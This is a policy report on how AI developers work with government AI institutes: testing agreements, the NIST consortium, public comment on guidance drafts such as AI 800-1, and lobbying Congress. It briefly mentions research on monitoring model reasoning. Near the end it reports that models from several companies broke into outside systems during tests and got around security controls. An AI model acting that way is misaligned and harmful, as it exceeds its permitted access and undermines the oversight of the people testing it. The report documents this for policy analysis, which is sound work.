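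Testing agreements can also include research. Microsoft's agreements with CAISI and UK AISI, for example, cover work on evaluation methods. Microsoft argues in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) that the science needs "more than isolated research or one-off testing". It offers its experience of running AI systems at global scale, which a small institute cannot acquire by itself.

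### The Google DeepMind memorandum

A memorandum of understanding commits the parties to much less than a CRADA does. In December 2025, Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, and Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, signed one. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) describes the "shared intent" of the company and the science ministry, then the home of UK AISI. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and it contains no financial commitments, according to the government's note to journalists (UK government, 2025). It also covers scientific research and the use of AI in public services, and is due to run for 36 months, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind, UK govt sign agreement on AI opportunities and security* (2025).

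Partners in a CRADA know at the start who will own an invention and what the government must keep secret. A memorandum like the British one leaves either side free to withdraw, and if the research produced something valuable, the two sides would probably need a contract to settle who owned it. The memorandum allows for such a contract because it doesn't affect binding agreements between them. Its advantage is that ministers and executives can sign it before anyone has worked out the details. The American institute also uses memoranda, including one with the General Services Administration.

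Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, set out Google DeepMind's side of the research. The company had let the institute test its most capable models since November 2023. It now promised to share "proprietary models, data and ideas" for research as well, to publish joint reports and to hold technical discussions. The partners chose three topics:

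- **Monitoring a model's reasoning.** Researchers want to use a model's chain of thought to see how it reaches its answers. Google DeepMind and UK AISI had already worked on this with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- **Social and emotional effects.** A model can follow its instructions correctly and still behave in ways that are bad for people, which Isaac and Larter call "socioaffective misalignment". A companion chatbot that keeps a lonely user talking all night would be an example.
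- **Effects on the economy.** The partners plan to simulate real work tasks and have experts score and validate them. They will then sort the tasks by features such as complexity, to help predict the long-term effect of AI on jobs.

Only the first of these topics has much to do with the institute's focus on security. Isaac and Larter don't mention which side proposed them. Either way, a research partnership can widen an institute's work beyond what its name suggests.

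The promise to share models and data is vague. Isaac and Larter don't specify which models, how much data or for how long, or say what would happen if the institute wanted to publish a finding that the company disliked. A joint report presumably needs the consent of both sides, so it is less independent than a report by the institute alone.

Scale has a similar arrangement in Singapore, where it signed a memorandum with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital sector. On 12 November 2026, two weeks after DualChem, they released SG-LegalClarify, a legal reasoning benchmark that tests 19 models on 1,860 scenarios from ten areas of Singaporean law (Sehwag, 2026, *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*). A good answer may depend on noticing that a fact is missing and asking for it. Scale made the same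 type of product as in the American project, but under a memorandum, so a CRADA is clearly not essential for building a benchmark with a government. A CRADA probably matters more for work on chemical weapons than for work on Singaporean law.

### Money, computing and staff

Companies also support research that an institute organises but does not carry out. The Alignment Project, which UK AISI set up in July 2025 with more than £15 million, funds outside researchers who study how to make AI systems behave as people intend. AISI listed Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the first backers, along with Canada's institute, British research agencies and several philanthropic funders. Amazon contributed up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the UK government. The credits let academics run experiments that their universities could not afford. Researchers could also apply for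 grants of up to £1 million.

OpenAI and Microsoft joined the UK's international coalition in February 2026, when its fund rose to £27 million. OpenAI's share is £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which is about a fifth of the fund and nearly half of the £12 million added then. Microsoft's share isn't public. At the same time, the institute awarded its first 60 grants, to projects in eight countries. OpenAI gives its own share as $7.5 million, and at that exchange rate the fund is worth more than three years of the American institute's budget.

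OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe. Frontier developers are well placed to do research that needs their own models and a lot of computing power, and OpenAI wants others to pursue different ideas. A charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps administer OpenAI's grant. The money funds research grants rather than UK AISI's testers, so OpenAI is not paying the people who evaluate its models. But UK AISI now runs a large programme that would be noticeably smaller without support from the companies it tests.

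Secondments, in which an employer lends staff to another organisation, are harder to find. American law allows them, since either side of a CRADA can provide personnel. Yet neither Scale's account of DualChem nor NIST's announcement about OpenMined mentions lent staff, or company money for new staff at the institute. Isaac and Larter write of research "combining our teams' expertise", which could mean that company staff work at the institute or only that the teams meet regularly by video call.

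### Joining the NIST AI Consortium

Most companies don't build frontier models or have a project large enough for their own agreement, so their main way to take part is the NIST AI Consortium. It has had more than 280 member organisations, and MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* mentions state and local governments and non-profits as well as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

NIST announced the consortium in November 2023, under its old name, and work began in January 2024 with about 200 members. Little is known about what they did. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted in May 2026 that NIST had published no records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST also stopped accepting new applications for a time.

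NIST reopened the consortium on 29 May 2026 with a new name and a wider purpose. According to NIST's announcement, it now covers measurement, innovation and adoption, and is also meant to promote the use of American AI. The change follows a recommendation in the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests that the consortium had been mostly inactive.

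An organisation applies with a letter of interest. NIST asks applicants what role they want, what expertise they have and which products, data or services they would use. It estimates that the form takes about five minutes. Applicants shouldn't include trade secrets, because NIST will not treat anything in the letter as confidential. There is no deadline, and NIST expects to review new letters about twice a year. Since October, NIST has also asked on its web page for knowledge of subjects such as "Super Intelligence Metrology" (AI measurement).

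Members can contribute many kinds of expertise, including security, system design, workforce skills, economic analysis and psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. A hospital group could describe how AI systems fail on a ward, and an examination company could help write better tests. Members can also offer data, models, computing infrastructure or a room for a workshop. NIST doesn't guarantee that it will use what they offer.

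According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST screens every applicant through internal procedures that it doesn't describe, and then invites those it accepts to sign a CRADA. This is the same type of contract as Scale's, but all members sign on the same terms. NIST may offer a different agreement to organisations that cannot legally sign a CRADA. Foreign organisations can apply, but individuals can't. NIST selects among complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis, so it may be worth applying early.

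The CRADA must name everyone from the organisation who contributes, even temporary helpers and people who never deal with NIST directly. To add someone, the member needs an amendment, and the new person cannot start until NIST returns the signed copy. This will be a nuisance for a company that often moves engineers between projects, but it gives NIST a complete list of the people involved, which is useful in a group that discusses chemical and biological security.

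The consortium has six task groups:

- **Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV)** works on a draft standard for finding out whether an AI system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use.
- **Annotation for AI Risks and Validity** helps to build tools for a NIST programme that assesses the risks and effects of AI.
- **AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods** looks for gaps and open questions in the science of testing, and decides which matter most.
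- **Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)** works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, so that analysts can use language models with more confidence.
- **AI Documentation Cards** prepares templates for describing datasets, models, whole systems and tests.
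- **Chemical and Biological Security**, which NIST is restarting from the earlier consortium, shares methods of measuring AI risks in those two fields.

A frontier developer will probably care most about the chemical and biological group, which is closest to what CAISI tests. The groups on testing and documentation are likely to be more useful to a company that buys AI or builds products on other companies' models. For example, a common template would make suppliers easier to compare.

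NIST also plans to give members a complete list of the consortium's activities, with their goals and outcomes, but it has not promised to make the list public.

### What members may say in public

In return, members agree under the amended CRADA to use only one fixed text when they speak publicly about the consortium. In it, the member states that it is collaborating with NIST to establish a new science of measurement for AI, and that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product. The text also directs readers to two official notices.

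In reply to a question about LinkedIn, NIST said that members may not post that they are excited to have joined the consortium. They may repost NIST's own announcements, but not news about the consortium from anyone else. If a member goes beyond the permitted text, NIST will take "appropriate action", which it doesn't define.

A member that wants to publish an op-ed or a similar article has to send the draft to the consortium's staff, who work with NIST's public affairs office to "review and clear the request". NIST does not explain on what grounds the office can refuse, or whether the rule covers an article on AI policy that never mentions the consortium. It probably does not, since the clause in the CRADA is about statements on the consortium, but a careful company would still ask before publishing.

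The fixed text is partly justified, because NIST has more than 280 members and would otherwise face many advertisements presenting membership as government endorsement. But a ban on false claims of endorsement would have been enough to prevent that. The fixed text also stops members from explaining what a task group is doing or complaining that it is going wrong. NIST published little about the earlier consortium, so the rule closes off the other obvious source of information. Companies that join for publicity will be disappointed, and outsiders will have trouble finding out which members influenced which parts of the work.

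### Zero drafts

The consortium's most direct route to influence is the zero draft, a preliminary standard that NIST prepares and then hands to a private standards body. Reaching consensus there can take a long time, and many people with useful knowledge of AI never take part. NIST hopes a thorough first draft will speed up the process and bring in more people.

NIST begins by proposing topics and asking which ones matter most. For each topic it chooses, it publishes a concept paper or outline, collects feedback, writes a full draft and revises it in further rounds. It then submits the draft to a standards body as a proposal. NIST picked two of the four topics on its initial list: public documentation of models and datasets, and testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The other two were a common vocabulary for AI systems, and technical measures against the risks of synthetic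 content.

Progress has been modest. NIST opened the project's web page in March 2025 and released the first full public draft, on documentation, in July 2026. It took comments on that draft until 16 September to inform a revision that may be the last. The TEVV document is still an outline and will provide a general framework instead of particular test methods. Neither document has been through the formal process that zero drafts are supposed to shorten, so it is too early to tell whether they save time.

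A company can contribute without joining the consortium. Dunietz, who leads the NIST group responsible for the drafts, lists it in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* as one of several sources of input, along with email, a working group on AI standards, and listening sessions that outside organisations arrange. A trade association could host a session and put its members' concerns to NIST directly. Written suggestions become part of the public record, but there is no public record of the consortium's discussions so far. A member of the right task group probably has more chances to argue a point and can do so less visibly.

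Small changes in wording can matter. The documentation draft, for example, lists the facts about a model or dataset that a developer "should or could" publish. A developer that would rather not disclose something about its training data would want that item moved from "should" to "could", while a customer that needs the information would want it to stay under "should". NIST makes the final decisions on the draft it submits, but the standards body can change it afterwards, so a company that persuades NIST may have to persuade the standards body too.

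## How does public comment work, and does it change the final text?

Anyone can submit corrections while an institute's draft guidance is open for comment, so a company can influence the guidance without having a contract with the institute. Competitors, campaigners and academics often comment too. Submitting a comment takes only staff time, but it is harder to find out whether the comment changed the final text.

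### From a request for information to a final text

NIST often begins by publishing a list of questions, called a request for information, before it writes a draft. It then publishes the draft for public comment, revises it, and releases either another draft or the final version. After President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, NIST completed all these steps for one document in about seven months.

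That December, NIST asked for information to help it carry out the order, which called for guidelines on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), among other things. Responses were due by 2 February 2024. Companies had no text to correct yet, so they mostly answered in general terms. Google wanted a general roadmap compatible with the global standards then in development, Axios (2024) reported, and IBM also asked for global harmonization. Salesforce was more specific, advising NIST not to rely mainly on watermarks (hidden marks) to detect AI-generated content and to study other methods too. Groups outside the AI industry also responded, including three music industry associations, whose joint response is the first entry on NIST's public list.

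NIST posted four drafts on 29 April 2024 and gave the public until 2 June to comment (NIST, 2024). One of NIST's lists of commenters includes OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, the AI research groups METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, housing charities, and the attorney general of Tennessee with 13 other states.

One of the four drafts was a guide to the risks of generative AI (AI 600-1). NIST published the final version on 26 July 2024, after considering written comments and holding workshops, according to Tech Policy Press (2024). That was less than eight weeks after the comment deadline. New research requested by a commenter would probably have taken too long to include in the final text, but NIST could have inserted a corrected sentence directly.

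Other documents take longer. On the same day, the US AI Safety Institute released its own first draft, AI 800-1, on preventing the misuse of powerful models. It replaced this with a second draft the following January and asked for comments again.

### Why NIST doesn't have to answer

When a US agency makes a binding regulation, the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires it to publish the proposal, accept comments and explain the final rule. The agency must also respond to significant comments, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). If it ignores a serious objection, a court can strike the rule down, so lawyers write comments partly with a later court challenge in mind.

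Voluntary guidance creates no legal duties, and the Act doesn't require an agency to invite comments on it or respond to them. A company whose comments NIST ignores will find it very hard to challenge this in court, and may not learn whether NIST considered and rejected its suggestion.

NIST still has a practical reason to listen, because voluntary guidance only works if companies find it usable. After the first round of comments on AI 800-1, NIST published a short summary of its main changes and credited feedback from "more than 70" experts in industry, universities and civil society. The summary was useful, but much less thorough than the point-by-point response people expect with a regulation.

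NIST has also become less open about the comments it receives. It posted the responses to its 2024 drafts on its website, including those on secure software development for generative AI. For a 2026 draft on benchmarks, CAISI said it did not plan to publish the feedback, so companies can no longer look up what their competitors asked for. Anyone can still request the emails under the Freedom of Information Act, but that takes time.

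### Three recent drafts

CAISI released AI 800-2, the draft on benchmarks, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for a model, and the draft covers benchmarks that software can run and mark. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft's practices fall into three groups: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

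CAISI asked which of these practices matter most, which are already established, and which are missing, wrong or unclear. It also asked which terms need a standard definition and when another kind of test would be better than a benchmark. Although the draft is mainly for technical staff, CAISI also invited comments from people who use test reports to make decisions, such as procurement specialists. A buyer who has been misled by a benchmark score may know of reporting problems that the developer's engineers don't.

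AI 200-2 is about testing AI in real use, and was open for comment from 7 August to 6 October 2026. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. The name combines the abbreviation for testing, evaluation, verification and validation with a reference to athletics contests. An AI system goes through a set of "events" that produce data on whatever the organisation wants to measure.

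NIST asked six questions about this draft. They covered the definitions of testing terms, whether the method is flexible enough, which kinds of testing it handles badly, whether it would help with new AI systems, which parts to change, and what to add. The method is meant to suit almost any kind of AI, so a company that had tried it on an unusual product could have given NIST a particularly useful answer.

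NIST also told commenters to leave out proprietary information, because it may release what they send. Staff may use AI to summarise or analyse the comments, though NIST promised that the data would not be used to train AI models. A company would be wise to state its main request plainly near the top, to help both staff and AI tools identify it.

SP 2400-801 is the only draft still open, with comments due by 22 February 2027. It covers how to evaluate uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using AI. Scale's test of chemistry graduates with and without a language model is an example of such an evaluation. Companies that have run similar studies could tell CAISSI how many participants they needed, what other tools the unassisted group could use, and how much the result changed when people had more time to learn to use the model. Commenters might also reasonably ask CAISSI to recommend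 that evaluators always report the number of participants, which Scale did not do.

### What makes a comment useful

A good comment quotes the faulty passage, gives evidence of the error and proposes replacement wording, so the official revising the draft knows what to change and why.

Few of the published comments on AI 800-1 do all of this. Frontier Model Forum (2024), a non-profit that the leading AI developers support, quoted the draft's advice to consult "external experts with relevant expertise". It asked what counted as relevant, and explained that judging a biological threat takes people such as virologists and microbiologists with laboratory experience. But it didn't propose replacement wording, such as "external experts, including scientists with laboratory experience in the field concerned", which an official could have quickly accepted or rejected.

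Researchers often have the best evidence. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gave CAISI findings from a Princeton group's own recent work on the reliability of AI agents. A company's internal test results could be just as valuable, but a public comment is the wrong place for results it wants to keep secret.

NetChoice (2024), a trade association of internet companies, took a very different approach to AI 800-1, arguing that NIST had no authority to issue such guidance, that the guidance would be voluntary only in name, and that Congress should make any rules. It quoted one of the draft's safeguards, stopping development if a model shows significant misuse risk, but proposed no alternative. It also spent about a page on another agency's plan for labelling AI in political advertisements. NIST could hardly have met these objections by editing the draft.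 The comment makes more sense as a public statement of position, which politicians and judges might also read.

### One industry comment, before and after

Readers can check what became of a comment by comparing the two drafts of AI 800-1, which covers "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public safety, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) is the first draft, and NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the second. The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for several developers, commented between the two drafts, on 9 September 2024, and made four requests.

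| Frontier Model Forum's request | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Say explicitly that developers should assess "marginal risk" | Compares a model with other tools, but doesn't present this as a marginal risk approach | Applies to marginal risk, and says so in the statement of scope |
| Explain which experts are relevant | "External experts with relevant expertise" | Still "relevant experts" in the practice on evaluating capabilities |
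| Warn that publishing details of tests can be dangerous | Suggests documentation for the public or selected parties | Adds that developers may need to limit what they share if details are sensitive |
| Distinguish models from the systems built on them | Focuses on models | Suggests testing a model without safeguards, with them, and inside a finished system |

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If a search engine gives the same dangerous answer, for example, the model's marginal risk on that question is low. The forum got the change it asked for, which matters to developers because it gives them a reason to discount some alarming test results.

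But NIST may well have made this change without the forum. The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI development, asked for the same thing, as did Abbate and Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Jung (2024) pointed NIST to the analysis of marginal risk in a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which, like NIST, is part of the Commerce Department. NIST therefore had a reason to use the same approach even if nobody had written in.

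There is better evidence that the forum influenced the change on sensitive details. It had suggested that developers publish some of their test prompts and data and keep the rest hidden. The 2025 draft recommends documenting "a representative subset of datasets used for each evaluation", which is close to that idea, and adds a sentence on limiting what developers share. But more than 70 experts gave feedback, and some of the others may have made the same point. The forum didn't propose exact wording, so the draft's text can't be matched to its comment.

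The forum's question about experts had less effect. The institute rewrote the passage the forum had quoted, and the new version mentions only "expert opinions". The institute also added a long appendix on chemical and biological misuse, but the practice on evaluating a model's capabilities still refers to relevant experts without naming any field.

A single company's comment shows a similar mixture. Mozilla's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* made four requests on behalf of open-source developers and smaller organisations. Mozilla wanted:

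- a description of AI development that included models people download and run themselves;
- practices suitable for organisations of every size;
- advice that open-source projects could follow;
- a scale of "gradients of access", from a chat window to a full download, with the risks of each step.

In the 2025 draft, the institute added that implementation "may vary depending on the size and resources of the developer". This acknowledges Mozilla's second point but doesn't say what a small developer may leave out. The institute also changed the goal of managing the risk of model theft to protecting a model from unauthorised access "(if necessary)", a qualification that makes sense for a developer who has already given the model away. It also tells developers who are testing safeguards to consider each level of access an attacker might have. This resembles Mozilla's scale, but it is one item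 in a list on red-teaming and does not set out the risks at each level.

The institute also gave more attention to companies that use other developers' models. In 2024 it wrote that parties other than the original developers were "not the focus of this document". In 2025 it changed this to "not the primary focus" and added a section of advice for eight groups, including cloud providers, app stores and users. SIIA (2024) and the AI Alliance had both asked for more on the rest of the supply chain. The alliance had also asked the institute to either cover everyone or ask less of the original developers. The institute partly did the first but kept developers as its main audience.

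The AI Alliance later announced that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) also welcomed several changes that matched the group's earlier feedback, such as more detail on timelines. Both may be right, because when a dozen organisations ask for overlapping changes, each can find some of its requests in the new text and report them to its members.

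NIST's largest concession to developers may be a change it did not advertise. The 2024 draft recommended that each developer "identify a level of misuse risk which the organization considers unacceptable", set a threshold for each type of threat, and document the thresholds. Outsiders could then have compared the developer's behaviour with limits set in advance. The 2025 version asks developers to match a model's expected capabilities to suitable safeguards and to consider their own "risk tolerances", so a developer can explain its safeguards without stating how much risk it would consider unacceptable.

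NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* does not list this change among its five key updates, and neither the Frontier Model Forum nor Mozilla requested it. The change made the text easier on developers, but NIST did not explain it. Someone else may have asked for it, or the staff may have concluded that nobody could yet set such thresholds well.

NIST could make commenters' influence easier to trace. For an outline of one of its zero drafts, NIST said it might acknowledge significant contributions. A short table of the main requests and NIST's decision on each would be more informative.

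Events outside the consultation can matter more than any comment. The second draft came out on 15 January 2025, and five days later President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. The comment period continued until 15 March, and organisations such as CDT (2025), a civil liberties group, still sent detailed responses. The institute's name and priorities changed in June.

### Workshops and meetings

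Companies also give their views in person, sometimes at meetings held alongside a written consultation. When NIST published a preliminary draft on cybersecurity and AI, for example, it asked for written comments and invited readers to a workshop about the draft on 14 January 2026. People who attend such workshops can ask officials what a passage means before objecting to it in writing.

Other workshops take place before there is a draft. For AI 800-4, a report on what happens after AI systems go into use, NIST drew on workshops with practitioners and a systematic review of published research. Participants may have more influence at this stage because they help decide which problems the document covers, while people who submit written comments on the finished draft have to work within that choice.

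The international network's meeting with companies in San Diego in December 2025 was even more closely connected to a public consultation. The meeting covered automated evaluations, and the following month CAISI released AI 800-2, a draft on the same subject. When the network published its areas of agreement on 13 February 2026, NIST noted that they reflected many of CAISI's ongoing efforts, including that draft.

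The public still had more than six weeks to comment. CAISI could change the American text afterwards, but ten governments had already announced a preliminary consensus that shared many of the draft's ideas. A company that attended the San Diego meeting could therefore make its case twice, once before the draft appeared and again in written comments. It could also hear what the institutes thought, which it could not do by submitting written comments. NIST has not published a record of who argued for what at the meeting.

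### How the EU drafted its code of practice

The European Commission consulted far more intensively on its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The AI Office opened the process on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, other companies, academics and civil society groups. Independent experts led four working groups and wrote the text. They published drafts in November, December and March, collected comments on each, and finished on 10 July 2025, about two months after the deadline in the Act.

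Developers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the experts who drafted the code. The Act itself lets the AI Office invite these developers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and the rest of industry may "support the process".

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that this gave large technology companies privileged access. In *Coded for Privileged Access*, they argued that other participants had far fewer chances to discuss the text. Reporters Without Borders had already left the process in protest at what it saw as a lack of protection for reliable information.

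The Commission justified the workshops at the start by saying that developers would be the main users of the code and that everyone else would receive minutes. This reasoning has some merit, because drafters need to find out whether developers can carry out a commitment. But everyone else sees the minutes only after the meeting, too late to correct a doubtful claim before the drafters hear it.

A change in how the drafts treated large-scale discrimination was especially controversial. The November text listed it as a systemic risk, the most serious category, which developers of the most advanced models would have to assess. By March it had moved to a list of additional risks for possible consideration. Under the final code, these developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyber-attack; and harmful manipulation.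 Other risks, including those to fundamental rights, remain considerations when developers look for further systemic risks.

Campaigners attributed this to industry influence. The sequence of drafts fits that explanation, but the experts may also have decided to concentrate on dangers specific to the most advanced models. The process left four public versions of the text to compare, two more than exist for AI 800-1.

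### Who comments, and who prevails

Political scientists have studied this question for American regulations, where both the comments and the agency's answers are usually public. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They compared what commenters wanted with how the rules changed between the proposed and final versions. Only business commenters influenced the final text, and their influence grew as their share of the comments rose.

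By contrast, an earlier study by Marissa Golden (1998) of 11 rules at three agencies found no undue business influence on the results, even though companies often dominated the comments. The later study deserves more weight because its sample is larger, but neither can fully separate influence from persuasion. A company may get its way because the agency fears it, or because it was the only commenter to explain that a requirement wouldn't work.

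These findings apply only partly to AI guidance. The agencies in both studies were writing binding rules and had a duty to respond to comments, which NIST doesn't have. Without that duty, an agency can more easily ignore a strong comment, whether it comes from a charity or a company. The commenters on AI 800-1 also don't divide neatly into business and the public. Mozilla, the AI Alliance and a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, all wanted the guidance to accommodate open models better. The researcher complained that the draft treated open-source AI as "an inconvenient afterthought". Some of the largest developers keep their best models closed and would gain little from such a change.

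Research on AI consultations has so far mostly described what people asked for. The Technology Policy Institute (2026), a think tank, reviewed the responses to a NIST request for information on securing AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions. It found repeated calls for shared infrastructure that no company would want to build alone. Google wanted benchmarks designed for agents. The defence contractor Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, supported a public database of AI vulnerabilities, like the one that exists for ordinary software.

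Anthropic and Microsoft both argued that federal definitions of a security incident don't fit an agent that causes harm while using access it was properly given. The Princeton researchers wanted protocols for measuring reliability, because critical infrastructure needs systems that work 99.9% to 99.999% of the time and current agents fall short. In what appears to be its response to the same request for comment, Anthropic also said that its agent products differ in design and in their relationship to the user, so the same security controls don't make sense for all of them.

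Here a developer and an academic group asked for things that could both go into the same guidance. A study of who prevails would need to trace these requests into NIST's later documents and focus on the points where commenters disagreed. That will be harder for AI 800-2, because CAISI doesn't plan to publish the comments.

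## What do companies ask politicians to do about the institutes?

A company that objects to a sentence in CAISI's guidance can write to CAISI, but it has to persuade Congress or the White House if it wants the centre to have more staff, a permanent place in law or the power to demand a model. A company's positions on the guidance and on the institute don't always match. In 2024 the trade association NetChoice told NIST that the agency had no authority to issue guidance on misuse. That autumn, three NetChoice members, Amazon, Google and Meta, signed a letter asking Congress to put the institute that wrote the guidance into law.

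No law establishes the American institute. The Commerce Secretary renamed it by announcement in 2025, and a later secretary could presumably close it the same way. Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then, according to ABC News. A law establishing the institute would set its tasks and make it harder to abolish, but would not guarantee it funding or a lasting director.

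### The letters of 2024

Technology companies and campaign groups lobbied together for the institute in its first year. In April 2024 more than 80 companies, universities and other organisations signed a letter asking Congress to fund NIST's full request for AI work in the next fiscal year (Federation of American Scientists, 2024). The federation sent the letter with the software trade association BSA and three advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

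In July ARI and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), another trade association, led a letter to the leaders of the two responsible committees. The signatories argued that a law would ensure that companies of every size had a say in drafting standards, and noted that NIST is not a regulator. OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon signed. Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face did not, but all three signed the letter that ITI and ARI (2024) sent to the party leaders in both chambers in October.

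The October letter asked Congress to pass a law by the end of the year authorising the institute and giving it resources for research and pre-deployment testing. It backed two bills that had already cleared committees, the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act and the House's AI Advancement and Reliability Act. Its main argument was that other countries were setting up institutes, and that without its own the United States would "risk letting other countries write the rules".

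More than 60 organisations signed, including the defence contractors Lockheed Martin and Palantir, the start-up Cohere, and campaign groups that usually want stricter rules for AI companies, such as Encode Justice. The open-model developers Hugging Face, Meta and EleutherAI (a non-profit research group) also signed. The most notable American frontier developer that did not sign was xAI.

Such a broad coalition was possible because the letter required little of its signatories. It did not specify a sum of money or ask Congress to make testing compulsory. Companies could sign because the institute had no powers, and safety groups could hope it would gain some later. Congress passed neither bill before its term ended in January 2025.

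### OpenAI's offer of March 2025

The new Trump administration then invited proposals for its AI Action Plan, with a deadline of 15 March 2025. Just Security, a law and policy journal, compared submissions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and found that federal preemption was a common theme. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

OpenAI linked preemption to the institute. In the company's submission, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership between AI companies and the federal government. The Commerce Department would oversee it, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". Companies would get a single "front door" to the government, which would test models on secure federal premises, share classified intelligence about threats and help develop technical standards.

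In return for taking part, companies would get an easier path to government contracts, protection for the information they shared, and relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane's example was SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models adopt safety plans, which the state's governor had vetoed six months earlier. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Lehane also told an interviewer that the government could give preemption to companies that let the institute review their models.

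The administration adopted something close to the first half of this proposal. That June, it renamed the institute CAISI, made it industry's "primary point of contact" for voluntary testing, and told it to look for back doors in foreign models, as OpenAI had also suggested. Other companies may have asked for the same things, so OpenAI's submission may not have caused the change. The administration could not carry out the second half by itself because overriding state law takes an act of Congress, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its submission.

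The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal move to preempt state AI laws since December 2025, arguing that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). If the group is right, CAISI cannot promise a company relief from state law in a testing agreement.

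### OpenAI and Anthropic ask for compulsory testing

OpenAI later asked for much stricter rules. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, calls for a law that would make CAISI permanent and require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before release. The evaluations would start only once the centre had enough expertise and capacity.

OpenAI makes unusually detailed requests for the centre itself. The director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet official. The centre would be able to hire quickly at competitive salaries, as the government's semiconductor programme could, and would have access to classified computers. It would also certify private assessors and give grants to new ones. OpenAI did not estimate the cost, but the centre could hardly do all this on its current $10 million a year.

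After evaluating a model, CAISI could recommend changes but could not block its release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Anthropic published its own framework eight days later. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the government should have the authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that this proposal went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance.

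| | OpenAI, March 2025 | OpenAI, June 2026 | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal testing | Voluntary | Compulsory for the most capable models | Compulsory for covered models |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | Government can block or reverse it |
| State laws | Participants exempt from rules on frontier model security | Congress overrides laws on the same frontier risks | Congress overrides only what a strong federal law covers |
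| Liability | Protection for participants | No blanket protection | Compliance gives no immunity |

Anthropic's (2026) framework would let Congress override state law only alongside a strong federal law on catastrophic risk, and would have courts settle any ambiguity in favour of the states. The company also publicly urged Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. OpenAI also wants the federal framework in place first, but its version gives the government less power.

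OpenAI returned to the subject in September 2026, after models from several companies had broken into outside systems during tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that the company wanted compulsory alignment evaluations before deployment and prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. It also supported four California bills. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which states agree on similar rules and Congress then makes them national law.

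The Next Web is suspicious of the list because large developers already do everything on it. Making these duties federal law would cost those developers little, while a smaller company might have to build a whole department to comply. This is a fair objection to a law that covers everyone, but a weaker one to a law limited to the few richest developers, and the main bill in Congress has a revenue threshold.

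Small software companies have asked for different things. ACT (2026), a trade association for app developers, wrote to Congress in March to support voluntary standards developed by industry and to ask it to remove barriers that keep small businesses out of the process. A company with ten employees is unlikely ever to have a model tested by CAISI, but a customer may well expect it to follow a NIST standard.

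### The exchange in Congress

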